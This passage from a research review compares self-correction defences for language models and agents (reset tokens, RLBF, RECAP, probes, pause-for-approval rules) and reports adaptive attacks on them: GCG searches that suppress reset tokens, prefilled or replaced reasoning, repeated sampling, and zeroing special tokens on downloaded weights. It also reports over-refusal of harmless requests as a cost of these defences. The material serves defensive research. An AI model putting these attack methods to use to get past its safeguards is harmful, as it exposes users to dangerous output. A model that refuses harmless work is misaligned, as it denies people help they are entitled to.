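where P is 1 if the judge prefers attempt i to attempt j, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. An attempt that refuses at once should therefore beat one that follows a malicious instruction for several steps and then stops. *Course-Correction* rewarded earlier turns in text in a similar way, but the timing is more important here because each extra step may have a lasting effect.

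The table shows results from before and after training, measured on tasks unlike those used in training. The harm score runs from 0 to 1. The last column covers attacks that plant instructions for the agent in the user's prompt.

| Model | Harm score on malicious tasks | Harmless tasks refused | Planted instructions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
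| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |

The abstract's figure of up to 50% less harmful behaviour comes from the first model. Phi-4 initially refused nearly half of the harmless tasks, and training made it more useful but less safe. GPT-5, which was given the same structure without the training, went from refusing no harmless tasks to refusing 24% of them.

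MOSAIC extends safety self-correction to tool use in that a model can learn to stop partway through a task. But refusing ends the task, and the training does not cover undoing the steps already taken. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise trains agents to refuse malicious users and to handle malicious tools safely. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closer to teaching recovery because it trains on corrected versions of an agent's failed attempts, but these can still teach the agent to avoid the mistake rather than to clean up after it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats cleanup as a separate task, in which an agent plans a route from a harmful state to a safe one. None of these four works shows a model learning through practice to reverse harm it has just caused, which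 would be the agent equivalent of RLBF.

Instead of relying on the model's judgement, the software can pause and ask a person. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often this would happen by marking where different rules would have required a pause in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their own rule requires one before any action that is compensable or harder to undo, and before the agent sends anything to an unapproved destination after reading data.

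| Rule for pausing | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no pause (of 770) | Attack actions caught (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 1,087 | 312 | 9 |
| Based on whether the tool reads or writes | 1,895 | 118 | 18 |
| Reversibility and data sent out | 1,904 | 119 | 29 |

The rule would have paused about 1.6 times per harmless run, and about 85% of the successful tasks would have included at least one pause. Some users would want to confirm a payment anyway, so not every pause is wasted. But a task may wait for hours if the user has stepped away, and users who see constant requests may start approving them without reading them.

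The rule's perfect score against attacks is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only the 29 of 47 successful attacks that the researchers could link to a particular action. The score also depends on counting a visit to a web page as a way to leak data. Without that assumption, the rule catches 18 of the 29. The recordings also can't show what a user would have decided at each pause.

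Waghmare and Sufi found that adding backups would remove only one of the agent's 1,904 pauses to ask permission. An action that the system can fully reverse needs no permission, so they assumed a saved copy of every private file that the agent added text to.

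## Attacks designed to defeat self-correction

A reset happens only if the model writes it, unlike a pause before a payment that software enforces regardless of the model's output. An attacker who knows this can try to stop the model from writing the reset. An attack designed to defeat a defence the attacker knows the model has is called an adaptive attack. The attacker's options depend on what they control.

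| What the attacker controls | Who has this control |
|---|---|
| The prompt | Any user |
| The sampling | Any user can ask again, and some services let customers adjust the randomness |
| The opening of the answer | Customers of services that accept prefilling |
| The reasoning | Customers of services that accept reasoning written by someone else |
| The special tokens and the weights | Anyone who runs the model on their own machine, who also controls everything above |

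An attacker can know a model's weights without controlling the copy under attack. Zhang and colleagues assume such an attacker in their tests of the reset token. This is realistic because some companies publish a model's weights and presumably run a version of the same model in their own products. The attacker can develop a prompt on a downloaded copy, where every token's probability is visible, and then send it to the company's server.

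### A classifier at every position

Zhang and colleagues suggest viewing a reset-trained model as a text generator with a classifier attached. At every position the model could write the reset token instead of continuing, so it in effect judges the whole text again each time. A filter that reads only finished answers makes one judgement per answer, while the reset model makes 200 in an answer of 200 tokens. If the model resets with probability ρᵢ at position i, the chance that a harmful answer of n tokens survives is

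$$P(\text{no reset}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\rho_i)$$

Even if the reset token has a probability of only 1% at each position, a 200-token answer has just a 13% chance of finishing without a reset. The attacker therefore has to suppress the token throughout the answer while also making the harmful answer likely. This is easier if the model always writes its most probable token, because the attacker then only has to keep the reset token from ranking first.

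The researchers built an adaptive attack with both aims. It extends GCG and runs for up to an hour per request on a high-end GPU, roughly four times the usual computation. The baseline models can't reset, so the attack on them is just GCG with a longer search.

| Model | Success against the baseline | Success against the reset-trained model | Answers containing a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
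| Llama | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

The attack suppressed resets. Under ordinary GCG, Gemma had reset in 53.0% of its answers and Llama in 69.0%. But the attack's success rate changed little, falling from 32.0% to 27.5% on Gemma and rising from 16.5% to 21.0% on Llama.

The reset rates help to explain why. Llama wrote 63.5% of its answers without a reset, but only 21.0% of all its answers were harmful, so at least 42.5% contained neither a reset nor anything the judge considered harmful. For Gemma the figure is at least 38%. In those cases the attack failed without a reset, perhaps because suppressing the reset token made it harder for the search to also elicit a harmful answer. A better search might succeed on some of these requests.

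Zhang and colleagues conclude that resets are hard to optimise away and that a larger search budget makes little difference. The Gemma result could also mean that the attack was weak. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use ordinary GCG, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well as GCG. This one did 4.5 points worse, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

Attackers can succeed more often than 27.5% and 21.0% of the time. AutoDAN, which was not designed with resets in mind, succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemma and 37.0% against Llama. The adaptive attack tried only to prevent resets, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that whatever follows a reset is safe, since a company could always substitute a fixed refusal. It did not try to get harmful output after a reset, which is when many of AutoDAN's successes against Llama came. The researchers suggest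 adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks against itself, as a next step.

### The same attack on RLBF

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* tested the same kind of attack on its own models, aiming to suppress the backtrack commands. The attack success rates for RLBF were the same as under ordinary GCG, 4.7% on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI. The rates for BSAFE+, which uses only supervised training, changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

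The attack's lack of effect on RLBF is hard to interpret. The defence may be robust because its command starts with one of several category tokens, which gives the attacker more to suppress than a single reset token. But the attack may also have been too weak to suppress much. When the researchers blocked the backtrack tokens themselves, harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, so an attack that stopped the model from backtracking should have had some visible effect. Knowing how often the models still backtracked under attack would help to settle this.

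The result is also not an independent check on the reset token, because the RLBF team did not attack the reset models. The adaptive tests of resets, RLBF and RECAP all come from the teams that built those defences. Those teams have less reason than a real attacker to keep improving an attack that fails.

### Asking ten times

An attacker with no technical skill can repeat a request until the model gives a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues measured this by sampling at a temperature of 1, which lets the model choose less probable tokens. With a single sample, the baseline Llama model gave harmful answers 14.4% of the time, compared with 5.2% when it always took the most probable token. The reset-trained model's rate rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

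They then sampled ten answers to each request and counted the requests that received at least one harmful answer. If every request carried the same risk p and the samples were independent, that share would be

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

The last column of the table gives the result of this formula.

| Model | Training | One sample | Ten samples | Ten samples, if risks were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Baseline | 25.2% | over 80% | 95% |
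| Gemma | Resets | 7.6% | 39% | 55% |
| Llama | Baseline | 14.4% | 66% | 79% |
| Llama | Resets | 2.8% | 16% | 25% |

The measured ten-sample rates for Llama are well below those the formula gives because the risk is concentrated in certain requests. A risky request may produce three or four harmful answers in ten tries, which all raise the single-sample average but count only once in the ten-sample rate. Other requests almost never produce a harmful answer, however often the attacker repeats them.

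A simplified calculation shows how concentrated the risk might be. Suppose that 21% of requests each had a 13.3% risk and the rest had none. The average risk would then be 2.8% and the ten-sample rate 16%, matching the reset-trained Llama. For the baseline, the same calculation gives 75% of requests with a risk of 19.2% each. Real risks are surely more spread out, so these figures are only rough. But they suggest that reset training makes many requests almost completely safe and leaves a smaller group nearly as risky as before.

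In the simplified case, the average understates the danger of the risky 21% of requests. An attacker using one of these requests would have a 76% chance of success within ten tries. But having the risk concentrated this way would also help developers, who could look for those requests and train on them.

The 16% is also close to GCG's 16.5% success rate against this model, although GCG requires access to the weights and a lot of computation. The two tests used different numbers of requests, so the comparison is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues say safety under repeated sampling is still far from what users expect.

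A service can stop customers from changing the sampling settings. According to Anthropic, a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets the temperature can return an error. This prevents a customer from increasing the randomness, but the customer can still send the same prompt again.

### Replacing the reasoning

In their main tests of RECAP, Peng and colleagues let the attacker write the first 200 words of the chain of thought, and the model continued from there. In a harder test, the attacker wrote the entire chain of thought and the model had to answer straight away. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to the 313 StrongREJECT requests. DAPO is the same reinforcement learning as RECAP, but without flawed reasoning in the training.

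| Model | Training | Opening of the reasoning inserted | All reasoning replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | DAPO | 79.23 | 70.29 |
| R1-8B | RECAP | 98.70 | 98.08 |
| R1-14B | DAPO | 80.51 | 73.48 |
| R1-14B | RECAP | 98.08 | 96.49 |

With all reasoning replaced, the RECAP models gave 6 and 11 harmful answers, compared with 93 and 83 for DAPO. Peng and colleagues describe this as an average improvement of 35.4%, a relative figure equivalent to about 25 percentage points.

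Reflection in the reasoning can't explain this success, because the model did not write any of the reasoning. Something must have kept the answers safe as the model wrote them. The model may have judged the request afresh, or learned to give little weight to reasoning that conflicts with the request. Without the chance to reflect, RECAP lost only 0.6 to 1.6 points, while DAPO lost seven to nine. So reflection seems to add little to RECAP's safety on these requests, although Peng and colleagues emphasise it. But StrongREJECT requests are blunt, and a model can recognise most of them as harmful without thinking for long. Reflection could matter more when the request is disguised.

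The other attack reinserts the flawed reasoning after the model has answered, with an instruction to start over. The scores, apparently for R1-8B, correspond to the following numbers of harmful answers out of 313.

| Training | One insertion | Two insertions | Three insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 65 | 93 | 95 |
| RECAP | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Peng and colleagues say that the decline in safety levels off with more rounds. It does for DAPO, but the model trained with RECAP gives two more harmful answers with each round, and three rounds are too few to show where that would stop. For both kinds of training, the scores after two insertions are identical to R1-8B's scores under full replacement. This may be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking for a copying error.

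Both attacks are adaptive in that they target recovery, but neither searches for the text that works best against RECAP. Zhang and colleagues did run this kind of search in their attack on resets. Peng and colleagues do rule out one simple explanation for RECAP's success, that the models recognise the style of DeepSeek-R1 and its imitators. They trained Qwen3-4B on flawed reasoning from a small Llama model and tested it with reasoning from R1-1.5B, and it still gave safe answers 99.68% of the time.

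Attackers who controlled only the prompt did better. The next table gives the success rates of GCG, CodeAttack (averaged over three versions) and ReNeLLM against R1-8B. ReNeLLM rewrites a harmful request and places it inside a harmless-looking task.

| Attack | Original | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.8% | 29.0% | 11.9% |
| ReNeLLM | 72.1% | 38.9% | 16.0% |
| CodeAttack | 77.4% | 42.6% | 18.1% |

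None of these attacks appeared in the training, and RECAP more than halves DAPO's attack success rate on each. But all three succeed several times as often as replacing the whole chain of thought, which worked on 1.9% of requests for the same model. The requests differ between the tests, so the exact ratio means little. The reset-trained Llama shows the same pattern, with prefilling succeeding 2.6% of the time and AutoDAN 37.0%. These methods train the model to recover from text that an attacker has written for it, and disguised requests are further from that training data. This may be why disguised requests succeed more often, even though writing the model's text seems to give the attacker a stronger position.

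### Who can still write the opening

For hosted models, the threat from prefilling has shrunk since researchers began working on these defences. In 2025, Anthropic recommended prefilling to developers as a "powerful technique". Its current documentation gives a general rule that Claude 4.6 and later models, and Claude Mythos Preview, do not support it. A request that ends with a partly written answer returns an error. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms the rule for those two models and advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which predates the change, is due to retire from Anthropic's own service on 30 November 2026.

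Anthropic has also made it harder to tamper with reasoning. Developers must send Claude's reasoning back in encrypted blocks with each new message, and the service rejects edited blocks from the latest answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check that the conversation before a block is unchanged. The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four slightly older models. Anthropic says the purpose is to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, and does not mention jailbreaks. Even so, the rules leave outsiders little room for the kind of tampering that Peng and colleagues tested. Peng and colleagues justify their attacks partly by saying that commercial services widely support prefilled reasoning, but they cite Anthropic advice from 2025 that is out of date for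 its newer models.

Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, reports that OpenAI's own service and Amazon's Bedrock block prefilling, while Google's Vertex AI accepts it for Gemini but blocks it for Claude Opus. Azure OpenAI accepted prefilled requests to GPT-4o that OpenAI's own service would have rejected. Whether an attacker can prefill a model therefore depends on the service hosting it as well as on the model. The common programs for running open models on one's own servers accept prefilling unless the operator blocks it.

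### Models anyone can download

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of the research institute FAR.AI measured how much this matters for open models. They tested 50 models with 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they tried 23 kinds of prefill in five versions each. They counted an answer as harmful only if two safety classifiers agreed that it gave substantial help.

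For nearly all the recent models, at least one prefill worked on close to 100% of the requests. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant of the large recent models, at 75%. Bigger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. Some of these models were already weak without prefilling. The updated DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests when the researchers asked 115 times.

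Some reasoning models resisted better, but it depended on which part of the output the attacker wrote. Prefilling the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B worked on only 25% of requests, while leaving the reasoning empty and prefilling the start of the answer worked on at least 99%. The second situation is similar to RECAP's full-replacement test, and GPT-OSS did far worse in it than the RECAP models. Leaving out the reasoning also lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy on MATH-500 by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill. Struppek and colleagues point out that many harmful requests call for facts rather than reasoning, so this loss may not matter to the attacker.

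Prefills written for a particular model were more effective than general ones. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general prefill succeeded on 32.4% of requests, while a tailored one succeeded on 54.8% with little refinement. A defence tested only against general prefills may therefore look stronger than it is.

Several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, often wrote detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the answer. Struppek and colleagues count these cases as successful attacks because the harmful reasoning was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. RECAP's tests score only the final answer, so these cases would be rated safe. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can read its reasoning, so a safe score on RECAP's tests does not show that the model would withhold harmful information.

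The reset token has a similar problem, because Zhang and colleagues' assumption that users cannot tamper with it holds only while a company runs the server. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves can set the token's probability to zero or read the draft written before the reset, without any adaptive attack.

Methods that use a special token differ in how much protection they keep without it. RLBF lost most of its protection when the researchers blocked its backtrack tokens, while the reset-trained Llama kept more than half of its improvement when resets became much less likely. Recovery examples and RECAP do not rely on a special token, so an attacker has no single token to block.

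Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the weights can still retrain the model, and they leave protection against this to future research. Struppek and colleagues also tested versions of three models whose safeguards others had removed by editing the weights. These versions gave harmful answers to between 78.2% and 98.3% of requests, about the same as the original models did when an attacker could try every prefill.

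## Costs in helpfulness, speed and compute

Defending a model against attacks affects all of its users, though few of them are attackers. The model may write worse answers or refuse harmless requests, and users may wait longer. The model may also write tokens that nobody reads, which the operator still pays for. Training also takes computing time before anyone uses the model.

The table sets out these costs for six methods. An empty cell means the researchers did not measure that cost. Each team used its own models and baseline, so the table doesn't rank the methods. MT-Bench is a set of questions with follow-ups, on subjects including writing and mathematics. A judge model scores the answers out of ten.

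| Method | Ordinary answers | Harmless requests refused | Delay | Extra tokens | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | AlpacaEval win rate 51.8% → 49.5% (Llama 2) | 12.8 points more on XSTest (Gemma 2) | None by design | None by design | 256 harmful requests |
| Reset token | MT-Bench 5.20 → 4.96 (Gemma), 6.68 → 7.12 (Llama) | | 1 second on harmful prompts | 12% less throughput on harmful prompts | 13,627 answer pairs |
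| RLBF | Benchmarks within 0.3 points | | 2.5–3.5 seconds less than BSAFE per correction | 73 fewer than BSAFE per correction | 800 GPU hours |
| RECAP | Mathematics equal or better | Slightly fewer | | About the same as DAPO | 32 or 64 GPUs |
| Progressive Self-Reflection | Benchmarks within 2 points | Little change on two models in the Princeton retest | Grows with the number of checks | One question per check | None, or a small predictor |
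| Hidden-state probe | Flags 0–1.8% of benchmark answers | 0.4% more on XSTest | 25 milliseconds per check | About one per check | A linear classifier |

### The quality of ordinary answers

Zhang, Chi and colleagues report that resets do not make a model less helpful. Llama's MT-Bench score rose by 0.44, but Gemma's fell by 0.24. SFT alone had moved the scores in the same directions, from 6.67 to 6.82 for Llama and from 5.05 to 4.88 for Gemma. There is no obvious reason why learning to reset would improve Llama's answers to ordinary questions, so its gain is probably noise from the training or the judge. If so, Gemma's smaller loss could be noise too. The scores rule out a large drop in helpfulness, but not a small one in Gemma, the smaller model.

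A much clearer loss came from poor training data. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* trained a model on data made with the BSAFE recipe and used Gemini 2.0 to compare its answers with those of a standard instruction-tuned model. The BSAFE-trained model won 28.2% of the comparisons and the standard model won 71.8%. With the BSAFE+ recipe, which plants violations in the model's own good answers, the split was 49.4% to 50.6%. The mathematics benchmarks that Sel and colleagues used for the original BSAFE had not revealed the problem, as they showed no loss.

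RLBF's own benchmark results are less reassuring than they look, because the head-to-head comparison covers only training on the BSAFE+ data, not a model that has also gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 3 8B on general knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BBH) and mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH). None of the eight scores changed by more than 0.3 points.

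Peng and colleagues tested RECAP on three sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | None | 90.32 | 81.00 | 70.00 |
| R1-8B | DAPO | 93.71 | 82.20 | 66.67 |
| R1-8B | RECAP | 93.72 | 83.60 | 70.00 |
| R1-14B | None | 95.20 | 86.40 | 86.67 |
| R1-14B | DAPO | 97.19 | 88.80 | 86.67 |
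| R1-14B | RECAP | 97.77 | 90.00 | 86.67 |

RECAP did not damage mathematical ability, but it is less clear whether it helped. The training included 3,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, so both RECAP and DAPO should improve results on those two tests. RECAP did not change either score on AIME, which the training did not draw on. RECAP's lead over DAPO on MATH-500 was six or seven problems out of 500.

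### Why good scores can hide refusals

Over-refusal affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Mathematics problems, MT-Bench and most general-knowledge questions bear little resemblance to harmful requests, so they are poor tests of over-refusal. A model that refused every request containing the word "kill" would still solve equations, but it would not help someone kill the mould in their shower.

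The DAPO version of R1-8B gained 3.4 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH-500, but its helpfulness on XSTest fell by 12.4 points. Judged by mathematics alone, the model would have seemed more useful after training.

Recovery examples have a similar effect. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues counted how many more harmless requests Gemma 2 9B refused after this training than before it. The increase was zero on two sets of mathematics problems and 12.8 points on XSTest, where the original model already refused 14.0%. (Their table could also mean that total refusals fell to 12.8%. But they write that the training substantially increases over-refusal, which fits only the first reading.)

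XSTest isn't enough by itself either. In the same comparison, the separate classifier Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.3% of answers on XSTest but 13.2% on MMLU, which includes questions on medicine and law. A company that chose it as a filter based on XSTest alone would therefore lose many more ordinary answers than it expected.

The R2D, SafeKey, R1-ACT, RECAP and Any-Depth Alignment papers all report results on XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark, as do Yuan and colleagues. The reset token and RLBF papers report tests only on ordinary questions and benchmarks. This is a serious gap because most of the methods in the independent Princeton test sharply raised over-refusal on Qwen3-8B.

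Counting refusals would not be enough to measure how much RLBF reduces helpfulness, because a false alarm can make the model rewrite a harmless sentence and carry on. The critic also flags trivial wording, so a model trained with it may learn to make many small edits that the user did not want. Evaluators would have to compare answers before and after correction to find out how often this happens.

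### The wait after a reset

To measure delay, Zhang, Chi and colleagues ran their Llama model on a single H100 GPU with software meant to simulate a real service. With resets, users waited one second longer on average for the first token that was not later discarded. Useful output per second fell by about 12%, so the same amount of useful text takes about 14% more computing time.

These figures come from the 1,033 harmful prompts in the safety test. The model reset on about half of them, so each reset probably added closer to two seconds.

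An operator can make resets rarer with a logit bias, a number b that the software adds to the token's score before the model's scores become probabilities. A reset with probability p then has the new probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{1-p+p\,e^{b}}$$

With b = −5, a reset probability of 99% falls to 40%, and 90% falls to 6%. If the model always picks its most probable token, it resets only where the reset token was originally at least about 150 times as likely as any other token.

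That setting eliminated most of the delay and throughput loss, and the model stayed about as safe, so most of the resets it prevented were probably unnecessary. The doubling of harmful answers described earlier came from a much stronger bias of −20.

On ordinary requests from the OpenAssistant dataset, resets had almost no effect on throughput and added only a small delay. The general part of the training data also came from OpenAssistant, so the model had trained on similar requests. Unnecessary resets might be more common in a service with more varied users.

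A simple calculation gives a sense of the average delay in mixed traffic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of requests are harmful, that the model resets on 50% of those and on 0.1% of the others, and that each reset adds one second. The mean delay is

$$(0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001) \times 1\ \text{s} \approx 0.006\ \text{s}$$

or 6 milliseconds. At two seconds per reset it would be 12. About six users in 1,000 would wait at all, and one of the six would have asked for something harmless. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the model reset on 1% of ordinary requests, the mean would be 15 milliseconds, and two-thirds of the delayed users would have made harmless requests.

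All of this assumes that the server displays drafts and deletes them after a reset. A server that hides drafts must hold back each answer until it is complete, because a reset can come at any token. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer would take ten seconds to appear, a much longer delay than resets cause for most users.

Resets seem to use computing time efficiently on harmful prompts. Zhang, Chi and colleagues sampled two answers to each request from the baseline models and kept the safer one. This doubles the amount of text generated and requires a classifier to choose between the answers, but the result was still less safe than a single answer from a reset-trained model.

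### Tokens thrown away in a correction

The methods differ in how much text a correction wastes. Suppose an answer contains g tokens of good text followed by v tokens of harmful text. The formulas in the table include each method's special tokens. BSAFE's formula counts v twice because the model repeats the harmful passage.

| Method | Wasted tokens | With g = 300 and v = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | g + v + 1 | 310 |
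| BSAFE | 2v + 2 | 20 |
| RLBF | v + 2 | 11 |

In the example, three good paragraphs precede the nine-token sentence about bleach and ammonia. Both partial methods waste far fewer tokens than a reset here, and they differ by only nine tokens. This difference grows with the length of the harmful passage.

When a correction occurred, RLBF used 72.6 fewer tokens on average than BSAFE. Rewriting RLBF's corrections in BSAFE's format added an average of 79.1 tokens. The saving per correction is about v, the length of the deleted passage, so in practice the models typically deleted several sentences at a time.

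The researchers estimate that this saves 2.5 to 3.5 seconds per correction on a hosted model and 5 to 10 seconds on a phone or similar device. The first estimate implies a speed of only 21 to 29 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second, the saving would be about 1.5 seconds. The saving is relative to BSAFE, and the researchers do not report how much slower a corrected answer is than one that needed no correction.

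RECAP does not delete any text, but it might make a model write more reasoning by training it to stop and question itself. Peng and colleagues compared the length of R1-14B's outputs after RECAP and after DAPO. Total length was similar, though RECAP led to slightly longer reasoning on safety and over-refusal prompts and shorter reasoning on mathematics. The comparison does not show whether both kinds of training made the outputs longer than the original model's.

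### Checks while the model writes

Methods that check an answer at intervals add computation to every request, even when they find nothing harmful. The amount depends largely on whether a check can reuse earlier computation. As a model writes, the software stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache. The probe in Any-Depth Alignment reads a hidden state from a branch of the same conversation, so it can use this cache.

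Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that each check took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, regardless of the answer's length. The model takes about as long to generate one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds about 4% to generation time, and checking every 100 tokens adds about 1%. The rethinking version writes up to 20 tokens at each check, which could add 80% when checking every 25 tokens or 20% when checking every 100.

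An external classifier took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to check a 10,000-token answer. These figures are for a classifier that rereads the whole answer at each check. One that kept its own cache between checks would be faster but would still need the memory. The classifier's weights also take up memory. Phan and colleagues note that adding Llama Guard to an eight-billion-parameter model roughly doubles the memory required.

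Progressive Self-Reflection needs no second model, but it may have to process more text. The published template puts part of the question before the text under review and the rest after it. Software that follows the template literally cannot reuse the cache, so the model must process the whole answer again at every check. With checks every 32 tokens, that means processing 4,352 tokens for a 512-token answer and 16,896 for a 1,024-token answer. Models process existing text much faster than they generate new text, so the delay grows less steeply than these totals suggest. Putting the whole question at the end would avoid most of the reprocessing.

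Phan and colleagues timed the method on SamSum, a set of harmless conversations to summarise. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct took 4,822 seconds with one check per answer, but 4,000 when a small predictor chose the number of checks, so the predictor must have skipped the check on many of these requests. Qwen 2.5 7B took 2,752 seconds with the predictor, about 35% less than with a fixed schedule of two checks. On harmful requests, the checks can save time because the model stops early instead of finishing a long harmful answer.

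Scores on summarisation, mathematics and general knowledge changed by at most 1.6 points when checks ran to the end of every answer. Some of these tests could hardly have shown a loss. Before any checks, Qwen scored 27.8% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

### Training time

The RLBF researchers report using about 800 A100 GPU hours to train each model. Supervised training took 250 of those hours and reinforcement learning took 550. A machine with eight such GPUs would need a little over four days to train one model.

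The 550 hours produced a large improvement on ordinary harmful requests but almost none against middle filling, so a developer concerned only with middle filling could stop after the supervised stage. Using a smaller critic can also save compute. Replacing the original critic with LLaMA 3 8B lowered critic accuracy on the researchers' handwritten cases from 98% to 82%, but the final models still gave harmful answers to only 2–4% of ordinary harmful requests, compared with 1–2% with the original critic.

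Peng and colleagues ran RECAP on 32 A100 GPUs for the 8B model and 64 for the 14B model. One pass through the 5,000 prompts, with 16 attempts at each, produces about 80,000 outputs of up to 8,000 tokens. DAPO requires the same work, so RECAP adds only the flawed reasoning, which a small model can write in advance. That reasoning also seems reusable, since Qwen3-4B did almost equally well with flawed reasoning from a one-billion-parameter Llama model and from R1-7B.

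Training the probe takes little compute because it only involves fitting a linear classifier. Its training set had 600,000 hidden states, and a developer has to collect a new set for each model.

Training happens once, whereas a run-time check adds to the cost of every answer. If a probe makes ten checks per answer and each occupies a GPU for 25 milliseconds, it uses as much GPU time as RLBF's training after

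$$\frac{800 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s}}{10 \times 0.025\ \text{s}} \approx 11.5\ \text{million answers}$$

The true number is probably higher, because a server handles many requests at once on one GPU and RLBF's corrections also use compute at run time. A popular chatbot could still reach it quickly, but a small service might never reach it and would then use less compute with the probe.
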